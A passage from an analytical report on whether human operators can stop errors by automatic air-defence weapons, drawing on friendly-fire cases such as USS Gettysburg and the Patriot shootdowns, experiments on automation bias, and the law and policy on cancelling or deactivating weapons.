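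The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later. The two most detailed press accounts, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, do not specify which Aegis mode the ship was using. But the investigators treated the shots as the commanding officer's decision and criticised him for it, so the computer probably did not fire on its own.

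The first jet appeared in the ship's combat information centre as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Several systems that should have identified it were unreliable. The friend-or-foe equipment had failed intermittently, and the watch team did not know it was out of order. According to TWZ, reports of such failures had not properly reached the chain of command. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

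People on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship fired both missiles between 2:25 and 2:26 a.m. Red Sea time on 22 December. The first jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it exploded and survived.

There was a brief chance to prevent the second launch. At 11:25, a legal officer on the carrier strike group's staff noticed friendly-aircraft markings on what the staff had taken for an enemy missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

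A hold ordered immediately after the first launch might have prevented the second, because the second jet's crew saw the first explosion and then another missile leaving the ship. An order five minutes later was far too late for either aircraft. It could still have protected other aircraft, since the Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The second missile followed the jet as the pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun it. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, both crew members saw the missile explode in the water. Neither Air Force Times nor TWZ mentions a command to destroy the missile, so it probably missed without one.

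The investigation found that the captain's decision was wrong, given all the information available to him. It also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. Officials told reporters that the friend-or-foe fault affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems since the accident.

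Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by then, according to Air Force Times, which helps explain why the crew expected missiles. We can't calculate an error rate from this figure because it is a count of attacks, not of the Navy's shots.

The Gettysburg accident closely resembles the loss of the Tornado 21 years earlier. In both cases, aircraft were returning from a strike, their identification signals did not get through, and the defenders had poor contact with the rest of their own force. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board had recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. A corridor could help even when a transponder has failed, if the defenders know where it runs and when aircraft will use it.

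### Accidents with guns

Guns have caused fewer well-documented accidents, and in most accounts the automatic mode was only part of the problem. By the usual account, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode during an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991. The gun fired at chaff that the battleship USS Missouri had released nearby, and a few rounds hit the Missouri without killing anyone.

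In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft with its Phalanx gun during an exercise. The A-6 was towing a target for the gun, and its two crew members ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's engagement area. If so, the gun worked as designed, and the mistake was the officer's in giving the order too early.

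In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa and killed nine soldiers. Early reports speculated about a computer fault, but the military's inquiry reportedly blamed a mechanical failure. If the cause was mechanical, the accident was more like a runaway machine in a factory than a robot turning on its own side, which is how writers sometimes present it.

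### Which accidents could a stop have changed?

The table sorts the cases by their main failure, although most had several causes.

| Case | Automatic fire | Main failure | What a stop could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No | Misidentification by the crew | Little, while the crew believed its own report |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Yes | Misidentification of chaff | Shortened the burst |
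| Yugiri, 1996 | Unclear | Wrong timing of the order to fire | Shortened the burst, perhaps too late |
| Tornado, 2003 | No | Misidentification | Probably saved the aircraft, if the crew had held fire before launch |
| Hornet, 2003 | Yes | False track and a misunderstood setting | Prevented the launch, or perhaps ended the engagement in flight |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Unclear | Malfunction | Shortened the burst, if the cut-out still worked |
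| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Probably not | Misidentification after equipment faults | Perhaps prevented the second launch |

The Hornet shootdown is the strongest case for an abort after launch, but the Army board and Hawley disagree about whether the director had enough evidence to use one. In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, holding fire would have been simpler and more effective than trying to abort a missile in flight.

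Anyone who can see a runaway gun can tell that it is dangerous. When a screen wrongly shows an incoming missile, the operator has no such sign that the system has failed, and all their training may favour firing quickly.

The people who could see the mistake were often not at the weapon's controls. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, they included aircrew who could see the missile coming and a legal officer who was not in charge of the weapons. The Raytheon technician in Iraq had to run into the command post. A stop button at the console does little to help them unless they can reach the operator quickly and the operator has clear instructions to hold fire when they call. The naval "check firing" rule, which lets anyone who sees danger stop the guns, is a good model, but it works only if the person at the weapon hears the call.

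People also disagree about whether such accidents are avoidable. Scharre applies to them the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from disasters such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw. On this view, better design reduces the number of accidents but cannot eliminate them, so people always need some way to limit the damage.

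*Machine Failing* replies that most of Patriot's problems were predictable. Operational tests had already shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in the operators' training. The Defense Science Board also found that the friend-or-foe system had performed badly in many earlier exercises. The article accepts that the false track in the Hornet case fits the normal-accident theory better.

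The evidence supports *Machine Failing* on the Tornado. Tighter criteria and a working transponder would have done more for its crew than any abort button. But a way to stop the system is still necessary, because the Army had known about some of these faults for years and went to war without fixing them.

Scharre also argues for keeping people in control because Patriot operators could halt the system once they realised something was wrong, which in his view kept a few accidents from becoming many. A fully autonomous battery with the same faults might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is plausible, particularly for the Tornado, because other aircraft with failed transponders could have met the same criteria. But the argument has limits, since the Hornet was shot down ten days after the Tornado, when commanders had already put the launchers on standby.

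The public record probably understates how often a stop has worked. Destroying a friendly aircraft leaves wreckage and usually leads to an inquiry, but when an operator holds fire and the supposed missile turns out to be an airliner, the only trace may be a line in a log. Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody can tell from them how many aircraft were saved by an alert operator and how many by luck.

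## Does a supervisor have time to stop an error?

A supervisor has about a minute to stop an error in some attacks and no usable time in others, depending on how far away the radar can detect an approaching object and how many objects arrive together. Extra seconds help only if the supervisor notices a reason to doubt the display, which people can miss even when they have time to look.

### From the horizon to the ship

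A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. Air bends radar waves slightly around the curve of the Earth, so engineers estimate the distance as:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, this gives about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second covers it in 31 seconds.

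The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 6 km away, their interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and the equipment needs 15 seconds to form a steady track, identify the object and prepare to fire.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 92 s | 31 s |
| Last 6 km, too close to the ship | −20 s | −7 s |
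| Interceptor's flight | −6 s | −6 s |
| Tracking, identifying and preparing | −15 s | −15 s |
| Left for a person to decide | 51 s | 3 s |

The deductions are invented and real ones vary, but most stay about the same however fast the missile flies. Tripling its speed therefore cuts the time left to decide from 51 seconds to three.

The radar may also detect the missile later than this. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2024), an American advocacy group, points out that cruise missiles fly low and reflect little radar energy, which greatly reduces the range at which radars detect them. If the ship's radar first detects the missile at 20 km, the operator has 26 seconds to judge the slower missile and no time to judge the faster one.

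Raising the radar gives the crew far more time. From an aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship, the radar horizon for the same missile is about 235 km away. The slower missile takes 13 minutes to cover that distance, and the faster one takes more than four. But the crew then depends on the aircraft's radar and its data link to the ship, both of which had problems on the night of the Gettysburg accident.

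### Eight missiles and one operator

If eight of the slower missiles cross the horizon together and one operator needs ten seconds to judge each, the operator finishes the fifth after 50 seconds, just in time, and the last three after the deadline. If the missiles arrive five seconds apart instead, the operator falls further behind with each one but still judges the eighth in time, 45 seconds after it appears. An attacker therefore gains a good deal by timing the missiles to arrive together. A second operator would solve the problem if the two divided the tracks clearly between them. Extra staff would not help against the faster missiles, because even the first decision takes longer than the three seconds available.

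When the operator runs out of time, the result depends on what the system does by default. If it needs human approval to fire, it does not fire at the last three missiles, which may hit the ship. If the operator has only a veto, the system fires at all eight, though nobody has checked three of the targets. If one of the eight is a friendly aircraft, an operator who checks them in random order has a five in eight chance of getting to it in time.

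Even that may be too optimistic, because ten seconds is little time to prove a computer wrong. An operator who trusts the display could approve eight shots in 16 seconds, at two seconds each, and would not have to do anything if the system fires unless vetoed. To stop a mistaken shot, the operator has to find evidence that the identification on the screen is wrong, perhaps by calling another ship or comparing the track with a flight plan. If this takes 20 seconds per object, the operator can check only two of the eight before the deadline, and the chance of checking the friendly aircraft falls to one in four. Approving shots quickly in an exercise therefore does not show that a crew could catch a mistaken one.

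A supervisor can have slightly longer to veto an engagement than to approve it if the interceptor accepts an abort command in flight. In this example, the difference is at most six seconds.

### Experiments with approval and veto

Researchers call human approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". These are levels five and six on a ten-level scale of automation from 1978. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts.

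The experimental results do not clearly favour either. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* summarises two earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised up to four simulated drones. Consent produced the best performance and situation awareness in the first experiment, but there was no difference in the second.

Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of computer support. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Everyone completed one session with seven unexpected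 events and another with 13.

During the sessions, messages in a chat window removed some targets from the list. An operator who missed or forgot a message could destroy a target that should have been spared. Across all four groups, operators made this error seven times in the busy sessions and once in the quieter ones. Each person had about three opportunities to make it in the busy session and two in the quieter one, so the error rates were roughly 19 and 4 per cent.

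The people with a veto best understood what was happening, judging by their answers to questions during the session. They had fewer tasks and more time to look at the screens, yet they destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups with intermediate support. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that this group had become complacent and let the computer fire without checking its targets against the updated list.

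The experiment is too small to establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The differences between the four groups in wrong targets destroyed were not statistically significant. The group with the least support also destroyed more wrong targets than the intermediate groups, and its members could not have left the job to the computer because they had to fire every weapon themselves. The effect of workload was statistically significant, so it is the safer finding to apply to a crew facing many missiles at once.

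*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the longer account of the experiment, adds that the veto group performed best on several measures but had more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. An armed force that judged the system by its average score could easily choose the veto and overlook its most serious errors. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may not be acceptable where a wrong shot would have very serious consequences. An air defence crew also has to weigh the danger of not firing, which the drone operators did not face in the same way because they were not about to be hit.

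The longer account also measured how long the drones waited for attention. Most of the delay occurred because operators hadn't realised that a drone needed them, and less because they were busy with another drone or entering commands, so faster controls would have done little to shorten it.

Some operators coped with overload better than others. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, left one circling for almost five minutes and missed six. In an automatic defence mode, however, if an operator concentrated on a few objects, the system would go on firing at the rest.

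### Why people agree with the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system has raised no alarm. If a weapon fires unless its supervisor vetoes the shot, doing nothing also lets a wrong shot go ahead. In an early test of a decision aid for supervising Tomahawk missiles, Cummings found signs that operators might develop this bias.

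A more accurate computer can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Such trust has some logic to it. If a computer identifies 999 objects out of 1,000 correctly, an operator who always agrees with it is wrong once. An operator who checks everything, catches the single mistake and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the correct identifications is wrong about ten times. Checking is better only if the mistaken shot would be at least ten times as harmful as a needless veto. An operator may also never see a mistake in training, so agreeing with the computer seems to work every time.

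The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a computer. Kahn and colleagues see the Vincennes crew as an example, because they rejected information from Aegis. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation may restrict it too much during a saturation attack, when it must operate with few restrictions.

Recent experiments on how people respond to AI advice are more encouraging. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task in an online survey. The cadets identified the target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task earlier. The cadets were less prone to automation bias.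 According to Defense One (2026), they were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken system, and they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

The result supports training, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the training made the difference. Cadets differ from the public in other ways, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described an experiment in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias and warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single study.

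In both experiments, people evaluated advice presented to them, whereas a supervisor of an automatic defence mode has to notice, perhaps after hours of correct operation, that a particular shot needs attention. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 on people supervising counter-drone weapons, the job most like supervising a ship's air defence, so the encouraging results may not carry over to it.

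*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that militaries most want autonomy in the conditions where automation bias is strongest and no human can step in. It adds that machine learning systems can fail without warning when given inputs unlike their training data. This is a serious problem for a veto, because an operator who has learned to recognise the faults of an older, rule-based system may not recognise these failures. The claim about bias is less secure, because few experiments have tested it in military conditions.

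### After hours with nothing to do

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how a crew could be vigilant at the right time. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the reply, considers it unrealistic to expect people to monitor an automated system with full attention through long, uneventful periods.

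Operators have sometimes performed well in simulated missions with very little to do, partly because they kept themselves busier than the task required. But a volunteer in a laboratory knows that the session will end in a few hours and that something will probably happen, while a Patriot crew may wait months for anything to happen.

Hawley attributes the minute of panic to a loss of situational awareness, which is an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An operator who makes every decision builds this understanding along the way, but a supervisor who has only been watching must rebuild it before judging whether to intervene. Hawley cites considerable evidence that such supervisors are slower to detect a problem and respond to it. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to catch up would have 31 seconds left for the slower missile but would be far too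 late for the faster one.

Supervisors can also lose track of what the machine is doing, as the tactical director apparently did before the Hornet shootdown. *Machine Failing* describes a similar problem outside air defence. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca and ten sailors died. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on people who had trained on older equipment.

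Skills fade over a longer period. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls can lose some of their ability to fly by hand, and Hawley expects the same to happen to anyone who rarely takes over from a machine. The US Army made this worse for Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War by reducing both the experience of the crews and their training. Even in 2017, according to Hawley, operators moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

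He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He draws mainly on professional experience and the research literature, and did not run a controlled comparison of trained and untrained crews. But unlike the researchers who ran the laboratory studies, he has watched real operators for more than 35 years.

### Does better training help?

The West Point results give some support to general education about AI. For Patriot crews, Hawley recommends more demanding training, with regular practice on difficult, unfamiliar cases. Before 2003, training consisted largely of rote drills, and a crew could qualify by performing the right steps in the right order. Such drills prepare people for situations the designers foresaw, which the computer usually handles well.

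The Army's limited changes after 2003 did not stop crews from making similar mistakes in tests, so a modest amount of extra training is probably not enough. The tests do not show how well a crew would perform after the much longer training Hawley wants, because the Army had not tried it when he wrote.

Simulators can help only with the situations their designers think to include, and Hawley doubts that routine sessions develop the skills needed in extreme situations. He points to aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control as places where people stay wary through long periods of safe operation. Their success depends on the habits of the whole organisation, which are harder to create than a new course.

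*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that organisations set standards for what users must understand about a system before they may operate it. Its case study of Airbus and Boeing shows that even highly trained pilots can develop automation bias because of how a cockpit presents information. Bode and Watts likewise consider strict training necessary but not sufficient in air defence.

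### Does a better display help?

More information can improve a decision. In the Carnegie Endowment's experiment, more detailed information removed the difference between how people treated human and AI advice. Those people had a file to read, so the result does not show that an operator with three seconds would benefit from a longer explanation.

In the MIT experiment, one level of computer support highlighted periods when it predicted the operator would be overloaded and suggested how to avoid them. Operators with this support performed worst in the busy sessions, while those with a plain table or timeline did better. Operators with the predictions concentrated on possible problems ten or 15 minutes away, treated them as being as likely as nearer ones despite the uncertainty, and neglected their immediate tasks.

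The same difficulty affects displays that try to explain an AI system's reasoning. Puscas considers them useful for preventing blind trust, but warns that they also make the interface more complex, which can weaken the operator's control.

A simpler improvement would be to show the operator which information the computer lacks. On the Gettysburg, the watch team did not know that the friend-or-foe equipment was not working. If a display shows "no friendly reply" both when an aircraft does not answer and when the ship's own equipment has failed, the operator may mistake a fault on the ship for evidence against the aircraft. Two different symbols would take no longer to read. Separate symbols might well have given the Gettysburg's crew a reason to doubt, though nobody can know whether they would have acted on it.

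### Narrower settings and fewer alerts

Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence individual decisions. Hawley traces this to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. The designers adapted Safeguard's logic for Patriot, which works in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. This history supports reserving automatic fire for the conditions in which the computer is least likely to be wrong.

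Given the warning times, one way a ship's crew could do this is to allow automatic fire only at objects that fly low and faster than 600 metres a second. No airliner does this and hardly any military aircraft can, so the computer would choose targets by itself mainly where mistakes are unlikely and a person has only seconds. Slower objects, which are easier to confuse with aircraft, would need approval from an operator, who would have up to 51 seconds to decide. The rule would be weakest against a volley of slow missiles, when the crew would need more operators or a temporary return to automatic fire. It would also not protect against a false track like the one that led to the loss of the Hornet, because the screen showed the speed of a missile that did not exist.

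Designers could also make the system alert the operator only to doubtful tracks. If the computer follows 200 objects during a watch and marks 5 per cent as doubtful, the operator has only ten to examine and can spend 20 times as long on each. In experiments with simulated drone flights, operators responded to collision warnings faster and more reliably when automation was doing more of the flying. This gives the idea some indirect support, but a collision warning is clear and tells the operator what to do, whereas a doubtful track has to be investigated.

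There seems to be no published trial of such selective alerts in air defence. Their success would depend on whether the computer can detect its own mistakes. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a computer that relied on those criteria might not have flagged it. Operators used to waiting for alerts would then be even less likely to question an object without one. A check against separate information, such as flight plans or another ship's radar, would be more likely to catch a classification error.

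### When does a veto work?

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a targeting decision. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to examine the computer's decision critically. Bode and Watts support a new treaty and studied systems involved in shootdowns, so their work is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it does. The conditions are still sensible, and operators also need enough time to apply what they know.

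A veto protects against errors when a few objects approach slowly, the operator has an independent source of information, and a refusal takes effect before the interceptor hits. It offers little protection when eight fast missiles arrive together, or when the operator's only information is the classification they are supposed to check. Hawley complains that decision-makers have claimed "positive human control" over air defences when this meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

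An armed force could measure the difference by inserting false tracks and friendly aircraft into exercises without warning the crew, then counting how many mistaken shots the crew stops in time. The exercises would have to include both long quiet watches and heavy attacks. They would also have to include real targets, because otherwise a crew could score perfectly by refusing every shot. Many repetitions would be needed. If a crew stopped 18 out of 20 mistaken shots, its success rate would be 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 68 to 99 per cent.

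## What do law and official policy require?

Under the law of war, people who realise an attack would be unlawful must call it off. No treaty requires all weapons to be recallable, and governments disagree about how far the duty to call off an attack implies that weapons should be recallable. American policy is more specific about stopping weapons, but the Pentagon can change it. States at the United Nations have drafted a clause on deactivation, which has no legal force yet.

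### The duty to cancel an attack

The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

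The duty begins only when the problem becomes apparent, so it depends on what people can see. If a battery's screen shows an airliner as an incoming missile, this rule does not require the crew to cancel the shot. The crew may still have broken another part of Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible beforehand to verify their targets.

Defensive fire also counts as an attack, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A battery that fires at what looks like an enemy bomber is therefore carrying out an attack, and its crew must stop if they realise the aircraft is an airliner. They must also consider the people on the ground whom falling debris might hit.

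The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 is mainly meant to protect civilians, so it does not cover most of the accidents with automatic defences. The Tornado, the Hornet and the Super Hornet all belonged to the defenders' own side. Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid shooting down their own pilots, but those reasons come more from military policy and self-interest than from Article 57.

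The law is less precise when a ship fires at an aircraft over the sea, as in the case of Iran Air 655. Article 49 limits the detailed rules mainly to warfare that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 sets a broader duty to take all reasonable precautions to avoid civilian losses. These surely include holding fire on an aircraft that the crew has recognised as an airliner, so the gap between the detailed rules and the broader duty is probably smaller than it looks. But the broader duty leaves more room to argue about which checks a ship's crew should have made.

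Most states have joined the protocol, but the United States and Türkiye have not. American diplomats still describe precautions in attack as an obligation, so the dispute with the United States is mainly about what those precautions involve.

### Does the duty require a recallable weapon?

Governments argued about this in Geneva on 1 September 2026, at a meeting of experts from the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that may contain small errors, Ireland had proposed that people must keep "the capacity to give effect to" their legal judgements throughout a weapon's operation.

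On a narrow reading, Article 57 binds people only while they can still act. Israel took a position close to this when it told the meeting that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it at every stage.

Pakistan objected that a commander could then satisfy the law by acting diligently before launch, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57, which in its view requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Norway accepted that a decision before activation is sometimes, but not always, enough.

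A fire-and-forget missile is a good test of the two readings. Suppose a pilot fires one at an army truck a minute's flight away. Forty seconds after launch, a school bus stops beside the truck. The pilot can see the bus but cannot stop the missile.

On the narrow reading, the pilot has not broken the duty to cancel, because nobody could have cancelled the attack. The legality of the strike depends on what the pilot knew at launch and whether the weapon was suitable. This fits military practice, since armed forces fire artillery shells and unguided rockets every day, and states do not treat these as illegal merely because nobody can recall them. The drawback of the narrow reading is that a state could reduce its soldiers' duties by buying weapons without an abort function.

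If the law instead required that a weapon be possible to recall at every moment, the missile and every artillery shell would be illegal. Hardly any government would accept that. Norway denied that the Irish wording meant this. It said that if the law requires a judgement at a certain point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

Norway's version makes the length of the attack important. Suppose civilians come close to a target once every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that they do so at least once during an attack lasting *t* hours is:

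1 − e^(−*t*/2)

This gives about 0.8 per cent for the one-minute missile, 28 per cent for a 40-minute flight and 99 per cent for a nine-hour search. The pilot can reasonably rely on what the area looked like at launch, but a commander who sends out a munition for nine hours would, instead of relying on that, need a working link, a much shorter search or an area where civilians almost never go.

This middle position is the most convincing of the three. It leaves ordinary missiles lawful but still covers states that buy weapons without an abort function, because Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing a weapon. If civilians may move into the area and a commander has two suitable munitions, only one of which can receive an abort command, the law favours using that one. The lack of an abort function therefore matters before launch, even though nobody can breach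 the duty to cancel once a weapon without one has been launched.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to interpret the law of war, took a similar view in Geneva. It holds that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but it does not think the law necessarily requires direct control over the weapon itself.

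Singapore objected to the Irish wording, citing air defence. It argued that threats can arrive within seconds, so a person is unlikely to have the mental capacity to intervene meaningfully while the system is operating. This argument is strong for a single shot at a fast missile, as the earlier figures on warning times confirm, but weaker for an automatic mode that stays on for hours. A crew that learns it has just fired at an airliner can still switch the mode off before the next shot, and the duty to suspend an attack would apply to that crew.

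Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. It suggested that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could still abort at any point in the authorised operation. That is too optimistic. Software can save the time a person needs to react, but it must first detect that something is wrong, and it cannot pull up a munition that is already too close to the ground.

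### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive goes further than Article 57 in one respect by setting requirements for the weapon as well as for the people who use it. If a weapon cannot keep to its limits on time and area, or to any other operational constraint that the commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get new input.

A weapon can meet this requirement even if nobody can stop it after launch. For example, a munition with no radio would comply if it reliably stopped searching at the time and boundary its commander had set. Under the directive, only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, allow a person to end an engagement.

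For deactivation, the directive requires an interface with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface must also show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A display that met this standard might have helped the tactical director in the Hornet case, who ordered the launchers to "ready" apparently without realising that the computer would then fire. But the directive lets designers decide what is clear enough and sets no maximum time for a shutdown.

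The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. Excluding manually guided munitions does little harm, because an operator steering a bomb can usually steer it away.

The Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, engineers must design AI capabilities so that people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive applies this principle to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. An older automatic defence that follows fixed rules may not count as AI, in which case only the directive's other requirements apply.

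The phrase "unintended behavior" also describes some of the worst mistakes poorly. The Patriot computer that classified the Tornado as a missile applied its criteria as its designers had written them, so a crew watching for erratic behaviour would have seen none. A lawyer could still call the result unintended, because nobody intended the computer to shoot down an allied aircraft.

The directive could change soon. The June memorandum's deadline for updating it passed on 3 September, apparently without a new version. Because the directive is an internal policy, an update could weaken or strengthen the duties on termination and deactivation without a vote in Congress.

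Congress has shown some interest in waivers of the policy. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the ETO AGORA online archive of AI laws and proposals, reproduces a provision that covers the directive and any successor to it. The Secretary of Defense would have to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver and explain the reasons. This would make waivers harder to hide from Congress, but the committees might learn of one only after the weapon was in use.

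The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages AI acting under human monitoring. This makes the directive's requirements more important, because monitoring protects people only if the monitors can stop the action in time.

### What other governments have promised

America's allies have made promises similar to the Pentagon's. In 2021 NATO adopted principles for the military use of AI. One of them, "governability", includes the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from 2023, gives the same two measures as examples of how states might respond to such behaviour. Neither document is legally binding. Both focus on unintended behaviour, so, like the Pentagon's principle, they are weak in cases where a system works as designed but picks the wrong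 target.

China has instead tried to define which autonomous weapons are unacceptable. One of its criteria is "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon is unacceptable only if it also has four other characteristics, including indiscriminate effects and the ability to evolve by learning. So although the criterion sounds stricter than the American principle, because it could lead to a ban, a munition that nobody can stop would remain acceptable if it could not learn. An ordinary loitering munition with a fixed target list would fall well outside the definition.

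### What "and/or" permits

The CCW states' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its task was to agree on elements for a possible international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, in its version of 18 December 2025, says states should ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons in a "timely manner" "and/or" that the weapons have a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon could meet the clause with either measure alone or with both.

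A loitering munition with a nine-hour self-destruct timer and no radio would therefore comply, although nobody could stop it during those nine hours. A missile battery would comply if its crew could switch it off, even if interceptors it had already launched kept flying. States that wanted people to be able to intervene in every case would have needed the word "and" in the clause. That would have ruled out munitions without a communications link, but it would also have required a self-destruct or similar mechanism on a ship's gun, which makes little sense. A more precise clause could have set different requirements for munitions and for the systems that launch them.

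The rest of the clause also leaves a lot of freedom. The draft does not define "timely", which could mean two seconds for a gun or an hour for a drone over the ocean. It sets no standard of reliability, although the M85 bomblet showed how badly a self-destruct mechanism can perform in combat. It introduces the measures with "should", so even a binding instrument with this wording might not have made them compulsory.

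The clause also does not mention aborting an engagement. A state could argue that it had complied by switching off a missile battery, even if a missile the battery had already fired was still heading for an airliner.

Other parts of the draft could matter more, such as the paragraph that prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Using the nine-hour munition might satisfy the deactivation clause and still break this rule if its commander had no idea what it would encounter in the eighth hour.

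### Rival wordings in September 2026

By September the clause seems to have become shorter. Ecuador, Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates all referred to timely deactivation or neutralisation but not to self-destruct. If they described the new draft accurately, a state could still choose either method.

The United States objected to the word "timely". It argued that the law of war does not set time limits on weapons in the abstract, and it proposed wording based on a CCW protocol that covers land mines. Under this wording, states would take measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate an autonomous weapon once it no longer served the military purpose for which they had activated it. This would suit a munition whose target has left the area better than it would suit a mistaken identification, because a battery about to fire at an airliner may still be serving its purpose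 of protecting a base.

The American delegation's second proposal for that problem was a separate measure to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, again to the extent feasible. It was partly a response to Ireland and others, who worried that a long time might pass between a human decision and the weapon's effects. The proposal improved on the December draft because it covered engagements that had already begun.

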